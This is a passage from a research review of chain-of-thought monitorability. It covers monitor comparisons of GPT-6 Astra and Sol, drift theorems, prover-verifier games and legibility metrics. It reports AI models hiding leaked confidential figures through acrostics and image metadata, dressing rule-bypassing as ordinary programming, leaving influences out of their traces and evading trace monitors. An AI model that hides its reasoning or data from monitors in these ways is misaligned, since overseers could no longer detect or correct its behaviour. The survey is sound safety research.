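| Impossible Coding Tasks | Remains among short traces; largely closed among long ones | Mostly where the monitor drew the line, partly Astra's wording |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Remains even among long traces | The trace gives a separate reason for the answer |
| Destructive Actions | Remains even among long traces | The trace gives a separate reason for the answer |

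The last two are the most worrying. The change to the prompt shifts Astra's answers, but the rationale in its traces seems independent of the change. Longer traces don't help the monitor if they leave out that influence. On the coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way around the rules as ordinary modular programming, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording less legible and consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

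### Differences that come from the monitor or the labels

Some of the scores that favoured Astra had little to do with the clarity of its traces. Among longer traces, Astra did slightly better than Sol on Confirmation Consent, which tests whether a model asks before risky actions, but their trace lengths barely overlapped and there were few positive cases. Astra's small lead on the coding tasks came from false alarms on Sol's traces, including the reversed hacks discussed earlier and tricks involving timing and precomputed results.

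The higher action-only score has several causes too. On Patient Opinion and on GPQA Encoded, another influence test, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often, which is a real improvement. On SHADE-Arena at high effort, Astra's lead came from a task where both models leaked the same confidential quarterly figures in a conference report. Astra usually put them in easily noticed encoded comments in the web page, while Sol used acrostics, image metadata, figure numbers and captions. Astra scored better because it hid the figures less skilfully, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them.

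On Confirmation Consent at medium effort, most of Astra's action-only lead came from two cases that the monitor missed for Sol. The monitor's errors in those cases were about whether approval came before the code ran and which clicks counted as the action needing approval, so the lead should not be read as a difference between the models.

### One monitor, two strength gaps

The monitor in all these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, running at a high reasoning effort, so it read both its own traces and those of Astra, a stronger model. Because of this difference in strength, Astra could have scored lower even if both models wrote equally clearly. Sol may also find its own style easier to follow. However, models sometimes judge their own actions too leniently, which would lower Sol's detection rate on its own traces.

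The difference in strength can't explain the effect of empty traces, because no monitor can find evidence in them. It probably also explains little of the gap on Patient Opinion and Destructive Actions, if Astra's traces do leave out the influence. It may explain more on the coding tasks, where the monitor had to decide whether a mild description of a workaround amounted to cheating, and a stronger monitor might have decided differently. Luo and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution, since weaker readers could use Sol's reasoning with little loss but did worse with Astra's.

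OpenAI could check whether the strength gap causes the drop by using several monitors, including one clearly weaker than both models and one at least as strong as Astra. If the drop is about the same size with every monitor, the strength gap isn't the cause.

OpenAI hasn't established why the traces changed. It observed that Astra became better at controlling its trace during reinforcement learning, for example by following instructions about how to word it. OpenAI's earlier models had not shown this pattern. As Astra's control increased, so did its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause the difference.

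The next release continued the trend in at least one respect. GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This result doesn't extend the comparison above, because evading a monitor is a different task from being read by one under ordinary conditions.

### What the drift theorems prove

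Sullivan and Koller come close to arguing that reinforcement learning necessarily makes traces less readable. If that were true, a developer could only choose how much legibility to give up for better performance. Their argument rests on the three theorems already mentioned, which depend heavily on how Sullivan and Koller define drift.

They compare the model with an imagined distribution P of human writing, which gives a probability to every pair of trace z and answer y that could follow a question x. The model has its own distribution π over the same pairs. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over questions:

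drift(π) = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

It measures how much more surprising human writing is under the model's probabilities than under P. It is zero when the two distributions match, and becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to something that people do write. By the ordinary rules of probability, it splits into two parts:

drift = drift in the traces + drift in the answers that follow a given trace

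The theorems assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability in both human writing and the model.

**Theorem 1.** Outcome-only reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on drift. Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. Suppose people write a plain trace 90% of the time and a cryptic one 10% of the time, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time after either. If the model goes from writing the plain trace 90% of the time to 0.1%, its reward stays at 80% while drift rises from 0 to about 5.9. If it writes the plain trace one time in a million, drift is about 12.1. Drift keeps growing without limit as the plain trace becomes rarer, and the reward stays at 80%.

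**Theorem 2.** Supervised fine-tuning limits how improbable the model can make any text. Here a training run is any sequence of models whose average surprisal on the training examples never rises. Every possible text has some weight in the data, so making any text extremely improbable would push that average above its starting value. The limit is finite but could be very high, and training examples written in a private idiom would teach the model that idiom.

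**Theorem 3.** For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. To get the maximum reward, a model must always give the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never gives them has infinite drift.

The third theorem is the basis for Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that monitorability can't improve at the frontier without a loss of performance. But nothing in it requires the traces to change. Take a question that people answer correctly 70% of the time, with one possible wrong answer, and a model that writes exactly the traces people write:

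| Model's correct answers | Drift in the traces | Drift in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.78 |
| 99.9999% | 0 | 3.5 |

In the last column, drift grows without limit even though each trace is one a person might have written. Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence may be entirely in the answers, but argue that it is still language drift. They give the example of a task so hard that people nearly always reason wrongly and give wrong answers. A model that answered correctly while producing only human traces would have to give right answers after faulty reasoning, so its words could no longer mean what they mean to us.

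That reply holds for a model that keeps the faulty traces. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English about a problem that people rarely reason about correctly. Its traces would then count as drift, even though a person could easily follow them. One example would be a clearly written proof of something nobody had managed to prove. The definition doesn't distinguish between using less human language and making fewer human errors.

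It also counts consistency as drift. If a model always explained a calculation in the same clear style, it would give almost no probability to the many other styles people use, so its drift would be large. The theorems therefore don't establish whether a more capable model has to be harder to read. Separately, Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't show how much drift practical training requires, and that for some tasks a good reward may need very little.

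Sullivan and Koller conclude from their own reading experiments that drift appears on tasks that are new to the model, where it has to discover a way of reasoning. When the base model can already produce the right kind of reasoning, training can simply make that reasoning more common.

### Reinforcement learning can improve the score

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, during reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and format. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning traces. The team trained separate versions on mathematics, code, science and instruction following (tasks with stated constraints), and others on mixtures of these, for 800 steps each.

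A fixed monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read traces from the successive checkpoints. Most of the tests added hints to questions in subjects from competition maths to medicine, and others covered sycophancy and sandbagging. The researchers dropped cases in which the addition changed fewer than 5% of answers, and scored the rest with the simple version of g-mean². These are the gains, averaged over the two models and a subset of the tests:

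| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early in training with every kind of data, then levelled off or fell slightly in several cases. Some losses don't show in the averages. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and considerably on code and sandbagging.

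Xiong and colleagues' method of calculating gains exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. The early figure is the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps minus the starting model, so picking the best tends to inflate it through chance error. The late figure is the change from that same peak, so the same error lowers it. If the true score never changed but each measurement had a standard error of 0.03, the best of six checkpoints would appear to gain nearly 0.04 on average. Most of the early gains are well above that, but the late changes of a few hundredths could be noise.

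The peak scores suggest that the choice of data matters more than reinforcement learning as such.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Everything together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Everything else first, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The last version trained for 1,200 steps, 600 on each part, so some of its lead may come from the extra training. For the DeepSeek model, instruction-following data alone produced a lower peak than the mixture without it. Instruction-following data seems to work best when added to other data.

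Performance and monitorability didn't reliably improve together. For the DeepSeek model, they rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Allowing longer responses during training sometimes reduced the gain in monitorability even as performance improved. Training on very hard problems produced almost no gain, and training on medium-difficulty problems produced more. OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor therefore doesn't mean that training a model to write longer traces will make it more monitorable.

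Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to less varied responses and the models' greater attention to the prompt. The answers did not come to depend more strongly on the traces. Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, less variety will often count as more drift, but here it accompanied better scores from the monitor.

These results are good evidence that outcome-only reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces easier to monitor. They are weaker evidence about a model like Astra, which was trained at an entirely different scale. The monitor was also many times larger than the models it monitored, so we can't tell from the study whether the traces would have become easier for a weaker model to monitor.

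### Training for shorter traces

Companies have a financial reason to shorten traces, because every token costs money to generate. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether training for brevity makes traces less useful. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed length and rewards it only if the answer is correct by then. A response that is already short faces no further pressure.
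- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested these models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- GLP compares several responses to the same problem and favours the shorter ones.

GLP's length score runs from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. In a group of three correct responses with 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the scores are 0.5, 0.17 and −0.5. The length score can lower a wrong answer's reward but can't raise it.

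The researchers then measured monitorability and what they call faithfulness. For monitorability, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the traces and judged whether a user's views or a misleading remark in a medical question had influenced the answer. For faithfulness, three other models saw a question with its trace and predicted how the original model would answer a related question, such as one about a similar patient with a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible gain in prediction accuracy that these three models achieved.

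The trained models mostly remained monitorable. They acknowledged influences about as often as before, except when their traces had become far shorter. Where the monitorability score fell, the drop correlated with how much a model's traces had shrunk from their original length, not with their absolute length. A model could therefore write longer traces than another and still be much less monitorable. Comparisons that match traces by length across model families need care, because 500 tokens may be ample for a model that has always been brief but a severe cut for one that used to write 3,000.

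The prediction scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, method and target length, but these were not always the combinations where the traces shrank most.

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |

ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering this score. Most of the losses elsewhere came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B the rest, no predictor can exceed 60% accuracy on that question, however good the explanation. Across the 15 combinations, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

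For example, before training, Olmo predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and it identified glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but it still identified prediabetic glucose as the main risk in its traces. The share of possible gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

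An evaluator comparing checkpoints can allow for this by sampling the model's answer to each question many times and working out the ceiling, which is the best accuracy any predictor could reach. Suppose readers predict 60% of answers without the trace and 75% with it, and the ceiling is 90%. The traces add 15 of a possible 30 points, or half. If the ceiling later falls to 75% and accuracy with the trace falls to 67.5%, while accuracy without it stays at 60%, the traces add 7.5 of a possible 15 points, which is still half. Measured against a ceiling of 100%, the share would have fallen from 0.38 to 0.19, and the evaluator might have attributed the drop to less legible traces.

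Inconsistency is only part of the explanation. Even before training, when changing the question changed the model's answer, readers tended to predict 2 to 3 points worse with the traces than without them. A perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used reader models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, larger than any of the models they trained. Repeating the tests with a weaker reader would show whether shorter traces remain usable when the reader can't fill in missing steps.

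### What the developers disclose

All of these comparisons need raw traces, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish about the leading closed models. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They checked for five things: outside access to raw traces and details of the model's design; legibility; faithfulness; the monitor's detection rate; and uplift, meaning how much better a monitor does when it sees the trace as well as the actions. They gave all three companies full marks for disclosing uplift and partial marks for the other four.

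The identical marks conceal large differences in what the companies measure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Its own measures | Its own measures | A rubric-based score close to the one the audit recommends |
| Faithfulness | Some tests, but no full suite | A score for "unfaithful thinking" in an automated audit of behaviour | Nothing systematic in its safety reports, though it has published separate research |
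| Detection | A combined score for ordinary conditions, and separate results when models try to evade | Several adversarial datasets, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena | LinuxArena, a version set in its own codebase, and decoy opportunities to misbehave |
| Uplift | Monitors with the trace, the actions or everything | SHADE-Arena with and without the reasoning | Monitors with the trace, the actions or both |

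Davies and Bearman recommend having a language model grade legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and calibrating it against human ratings. For faithfulness, they recommend a suite of tests, because no single test detects every way a trace can mislead.

We can't yet use scores from different companies to tell whose model is easiest to monitor. The companies use different tasks, definitions and test conditions, and most of the tests are private. If one company reports a detection rate of 90% and another reports 80%, the first may have used easier tasks or a better monitor. A company gets full marks for uplift if it reports it, even if its figure isn't comparable with anyone else's.

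Uplift can also change for reasons unrelated to the trace. Suppose a monitor scores 0.50 from actions alone and 0.85 from all the evidence, then 0.60 and 0.75 for the next model. Uplift has fallen from 0.35 to 0.15, but 0.10 of that fall comes from the actions becoming easier to judge. Astra's actions-only score also rose while its score from all the evidence fell, so the drop in its uplift would overstate how much worse the combined evidence had become.

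Davies and Bearman argue that reporting all five indicators is feasible because, for each one, at least one company has already reported something. That seems right for partial reports, but their own audit found no company that fully disclosed four of the five, so whether full disclosure is practical remains untested. They also chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game. This lets a company change its test between models, and outsiders then can't tell whether the traces or the test changed.

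They recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, using evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation. Companies have shared raw traces before, under agreed terms, in a pilot assessment by METR. With that access, an outside team could give every company's model the same tasks, have the same panel of readers score the traces, and publish the results broken down by trace length.

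## Does the score measure legibility?

Ranking every company's models with one panel of readers is worthwhile only if the readers' scores measure legibility. We can check this by comparing the scores with other signs that a text is easy to follow, such as whether weak models and people can find the mistakes in it. We can also look for traces that would score well but contain little information about how the model reached its answer.

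### Weak models looking for mistakes

If a legible trace is one that a weak model can use, a weak model that can continue a trace should also be able to check it. Roytburg and colleagues compared each model's first-order transfer utility with how well small monitors found mistakes in its complete traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted some of the mistakes into correct traces, as in the competence check on readers. The others occurred naturally, on problems that most of the models got wrong.

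The table shows how transfer utility correlated with the performance of one monitor, Phi-3-Mini. Precision is the share of its flags that were correct, and F1 combines precision with the detection rate.

| Test | Mistakes | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | F1, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Planted | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.845 | 0.745 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
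| LSAT | Planted | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Natural | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | Planted | 0.77 | −0.36 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

On maths, the monitor did better on traces from models with high transfer utility, and trace length explains only part of this. The differences between models were small for planted mistakes, with F1 between 0.80 and 0.93, but larger for natural ones. The monitor caught 73% of Kimi-K2's wrong traces and only 35% of those from GPT-OSS-120B, which is the most accurate of the models but has one of the lowest transfer scores.

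On the LSAT, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more planted mistakes caught. Roytburg and colleagues think that when a task is hard for the monitor, a clear trace can stop it from raising false alarms without enabling it to find every error. After they controlled for length, transfer utility still had a correlation of 0.73 with precision, the share of the monitor's flags that were right. But precision also depends on the proportion of traces that are correct. On Qwen3-8B's LSAT traces, the monitor caught 40% of the planted mistakes and only 12.8% of its flags were right, so it must have flagged about 2.7 correct traces for every wrong trace in the set. If the proportion of correct traces varied between models, precision would vary too, even if the monitor read every model's traces equally well.

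On GPQA, no correlation remained after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues explain this by saying that checking graduate-level science takes factual knowledge that small monitors lack and can't get from the trace. That is plausible, because the monitors did little better than guessing on GPQA, which also makes the GPQA results poor evidence for or against transfer utility as a measure of legibility.

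The maths result leaves out one of the twelve models, OpenReasoning-32B, which had the second-highest transfer score. With only eleven models, the 95% intervals are wide, running from roughly 0.5 to 0.96 around 0.845 and from roughly 0.2 to 0.94 around 0.745.

Phi-3-Mini was one of the two readers used to produce the transfer scores, so the agreement could partly reflect its quirks. The best evidence against this comes from OLMo-3-7B, which was not used for those scores but produced almost the same correlation for planted maths mistakes (0.84, or 0.82 controlling for length). However, OLMo's correlation for natural mistakes was only 0.14. Llama-3.2-1B's was −0.61 for planted mistakes, but it had failed the competence check.

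Roytburg and colleagues stress that their data are correlational. Models with high transfer scores differ from the others in many ways, any of which could make the models' mistakes easier to find. A stronger test would be to take one model's traces, add or remove intermediate steps, and see whether transfer utility and the monitor's performance change together.

### Ratings against a rubric

A language model can also rate a trace directly. Emmons and colleagues wrote a prompt for a capable model to rate a trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. The legibility rating measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace. The coverage rating measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output.

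The legibility and coverage ratings can differ sharply. If someone asks in English for the longest side of a triangle and the model gives its full reasoning in German, the trace gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace that contains only the step of computing √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it omits where the 25 came from. Neither rating is meant to penalise length or wrong turns, though some traces lost marks for legibility because they were repetitive and circular.

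Emmons and colleagues rated only correct answers to hard questions, to avoid confusing unclear writing with lack of ability. They first checked the rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on versions of a trace for one chemistry problem that they had made progressively more nonsensical or less complete. They revised the rater's prompt until the ratings matched their expectations, so this check calibrated the rater but didn't test it independently.

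They then damaged a larger set of traces automatically. Ciphers, invented languages and nonsense words cut legibility ratings to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs or important steps lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility. The rater can therefore detect severe damage, but these checks don't show how closely its ratings of ordinary traces would match people's.

The ordinary traces all scored close to the maximum:

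| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B has an almost perfect legibility score here but ranked second from last for transfer utility. The tasks were different, and transfer utility favours models that write long traces, but the raters' strength may also matter. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's abilities affect which steps a trace can omit and still be rated legible. Gemini 2.5 Pro may accept a jump in reasoning that Phi-3-Mini could not follow.

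The rubric does have an advantage over prediction tests, because it gives a low coverage rating to a trace that states only the answer, while a reader could predict the answer very well from that trace. The rubric also takes little enough compute to run on every new model. It makes sense to use both, and to read some traces by hand when their results differ.

### Can people check what a weak model can check?

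Neither of these comparisons involves people, who are the readers that matter most in the end. The best evidence about them comes from prover-verifier games. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score how convincing they were. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
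2. The prover received one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that did so.

The sneaky solutions trained the verifier to spot errors in convincing text. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too by giving them 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct.

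For comparison, they trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when evaluating these solutions as with less optimised ones.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check over the training rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as solutions from before training, although the prover had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the prover rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot as they became harder for the verifier to spot, but this result comes from a pilot study with design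 flaws.

The verifier's size mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers trained on between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these problems, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything and that a prover can too easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. This supports choosing a reader clearly weaker than the model but still competent at the task.

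So what is clear to a small model can also be clear to a person, at least for school maths. However, the people in this study checked solutions rather than predicting a model's behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that a legible solution, in their sense, lets a reader verify the answer regardless of how the prover found it. A model could find an answer by one method and write out a clean proof that uses another.

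### Text that models can use and people can't

If models can use text that people can't follow, a weaker model could score well on a trace that no person can read. Jose (2025) found long stretches of nonsense in DeepSeek-R1's traces and argued that models got some benefit from such text.

The evidence has since become much weaker. The rerun in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* used a different hosting company, and R1's traces were more readable and more often led to the right answer. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces ended in wrong answers. On the questions with the most illegible traces, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. The illegible text probably came from a faulty installation of the model. Another researcher, commenting on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reports similar trouble reproducing the R1 results.

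Jose accepts that faulty installations contaminated the results and that the paper doesn't properly support some of its conclusions, but defends part of the paper. Across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, a trace's legibility had very little overall correlation with whether its answer was correct. Jose also argues that illegible reasoning could be better for a model than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would be better still. The person who did the rerun suspects that the gibberish didn't help in that sense either, but hasn't tested it.

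Even without the example of R1's gibberish, it is reasonable to worry that a weaker model can predict from text that people can't follow. The readers in Anwar and colleagues' study could predict answers from enciphered traces, and in Bhambri and colleagues' study, the traces that people found least interpretable were the best for training another model. Having people try the same prediction task on a sample of traces would test this. If the weaker model does well and people do badly, the score shows that models can use the text but not that people can follow it.

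### Which steps mattered?

A weaker model can easily predict from a tidy rationalisation. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, for example, models gave coherent arguments for contradictory answers. Testing only on tasks that need the reasoning removes many such cases, but Bürger and colleagues found that traces left out some influences even on those tasks. Even a necessary and readable trace may not show which steps were important.

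Du and colleagues restarted models 50 times from each point in their traces. They call a step consequential if it changes the chance of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points. In maths traces by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, less than 2% of steps were consequential.

They then tested whether other models could find these steps from the text. The best of four judges without special training scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the labels. Training helped, but mostly on traces that ended in wrong answers. Each trained model ranked the steps by predicted importance, and the table shows what share of its top 0.5% were consequential. The last column shows the share achievable given the noise.

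| Final answer | Consequential steps among the top picks | Achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | About 62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

The difference may be partly an artefact, because wrong answers often appear abruptly at the end of the reasoning, which makes the consequential step easy to find. For correct answers, a larger judge was not much better than a small one, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text contains little of the information needed.

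One reply is that Du and colleagues' measure isn't what most people mean by importance. They explain that a model working out a logical expression may need a certain intermediate result, but if it would almost always have found that result anyway, writing it down doesn't change its chance of success. A judge that picks out this step has found one the argument needs, but not one that made the model more likely to succeed. The logic matters for checking an argument, but the change in probability is more informative about why the model gave this answer and not another. Rerunning the model is a better way to find that change than reading the trace.

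Du and colleagues also asked Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, to judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 real-life stories. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its traces when the prompt contained no cue, but in only 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. In most cases the cue had largely determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so even a step that mentioned the cue made little difference. A reader could have predicted these answers very easily.

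### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A trace may also contain the right reasoning but give a false impression of when the model settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, to estimate how much probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each step. They counted the model as committed once that probability passed 30%, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text.

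The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The most common mismatch, 58% of those detected, was a step during which the internal reading hardly changed. Usually the model seemed to have settled on an answer but kept writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B appeared to settle on an answer by the second step of a science question, then kept exploring the question for the rest of the trace.

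Interventions support this account. When Li and colleagues cut traces at such steps, the models were about 8 percentage points more accurate than with cuts at random steps. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

The figure of 61.9% is less reliable. The internal reading tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when the model has settled on a wrong one. The text counts as having reached the answer as soon as the correct answer appears, even if the model mentions it only as one possibility. A 30% probability is weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer, though the result was similar with thresholds from 10% to 50%.

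Li and colleagues also used three language models as judges to classify mismatches from the text alone. In 82% of cases, the judges chose "premature convergence" (settling on the answer well before the trace states it) where the internal readings indicated the most common mismatch. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that inspecting only the text misses much of the behaviour. But both labels can describe a model that settled on its answer early, so the judges may have noticed the main problem but named it differently.

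This is a serious complication for tests that cut traces into prefixes. The reader's accuracy may climb steadily through the trace even if the model had the answer from the start, which would make it look as if the model worked the answer out gradually. An evaluator can check for this by making the original model answer at every cut too. If the model gives its final answer after a tenth of the trace and the reader can't do so until eight tenths, the text in between probably helped the reader more than it helped the model.

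The later text can still be useful. A proof written after someone has guessed the answer is no less legible than one written before. Li and colleagues don't conclude that long traces are generally empty. However, restricting tests to tasks that need the reasoning may not solve the timing problem. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, writing out the reasoning tended to help most where the trace was least reliable about timing (a correlation of −0.42), although much of that correlation comes from one set of planning puzzles.

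### Right answers from invalid reasoning

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems because ordinary reasoning is hard to check mechanically. In these problems, a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained small models, the size of GPT-2, only on valid traces. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. But on the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces.

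More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and grammar but used the wrong quantities. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 other organs. To find the organs per manatee, a model should add the 21 glands to the 18 other organs. If it adds the 21 manatees to the 18 organs instead, it still gets 39, but the step is meaningless. A reader predicting the answer would be right and would have no reason to notice the mistake.

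Luck may explain a good part of the 31.6%. The model got 58% of the hardest problems right. About 18% of all its attempts had a correct answer and an invalid trace, and about 40% had a correct answer and a valid trace. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. If the 60% of attempts that didn't have both a correct answer and a valid trace had the same chance of being right by luck, that would account for about 9 of the 18 percentage points.

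In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on data that paired each problem with a trace from another one. These models still got 82% of familiar problems right, mostly the short ones, while writing traces about the wrong problem every time. A weaker reader would probably do badly with these traces, and its low score would be a correct sign that something was wrong. But models trained on lightly shuffled traces got 60% of the hardest problems right, compared with 58% for the model trained on clean traces, even though none of the traces they wrote passed the checks.

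These were tiny models trained on one kind of problem, and Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't prove that no useful reasoning took place. The results support a fairly narrow conclusion, that predicting the answer tests whether the trace points to it but not whether the argument is valid. A weaker reader can also look for mistakes, which does test the argument, so an evaluator who cares about valid reasoning should score the reader on both.

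### Training on the score

If a developer rewarded a model for traces that a weaker reader can use, the model would probably learn to state the answer at the start, since that is the easiest way to help the reader predict it. Existing reward models, which estimate how good a response is, don't seem to give higher ratings to traces that a weaker reader can use. Roytburg and colleagues compared transfer utility with ratings from two of these models and found almost no relationship for individual traces.

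Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of this by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the verifier on its solutions. The prover generally took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. People became no better at judging the solutions, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot study. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their ratings for the same general reason, that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is used as a target.

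The main prover-verifier experiment is the best reply to this objection. Training against a weak model preserved legibility there because the prover also had to be correct in its helpful role, and the sneaky solutions kept the verifier able to detect errors. This method requires problems with known answers. It also protects only against wrong solutions, and a model with a harmful plan could write a correct solution.

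Kirchner and colleagues suggest leaving the original reasoning alone and training a second model to rewrite it in a readable form. They warn that any pressure on the reasoning itself could limit the model's performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee (2026) take this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then train a translator to put its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check.

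Separating the solver from the translator should reduce the legibility tax, and it puts no pressure on the solver's trace. But a weaker reader's score on the translation measures the translator's writing. The translator might repair a faulty step or leave out something suspicious, so a monitor looking for misbehaviour would still need the original trace.

If a developer trains a model on the score, it should keep some readers and tasks out of training. If the score then rises with the training reader but not with the others, that would suggest the model has adapted to that one reader.

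### When the model can change its trace

A score from ordinary tests may not apply to a model that is trying to avoid detection. OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra system card that models can make their reasoning harder to monitor when a prompt asks them to. A model that recognises a test could also write more clearly during it than it does elsewhere.

Developers have to check how well each new model can control its chain of thought. The standard reassurance is that models are bad at this, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents the difficulty as reassuring for safety. That was a good argument for earlier models, but Astra became better at controlling its trace during training.

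Emmons and colleagues' more lasting defence is that a measure of default legibility is useful even if a model could deliberately defeat it. A developer can use a drop in the score as a sign that a change in training or design has made traces harder to read, even before evasion is a concern. Emmons and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for models that try to evade monitoring. They also recommend decoy opportunities to misbehave, to test whether a model hides its bad reasoning when there appears to be something to gain.
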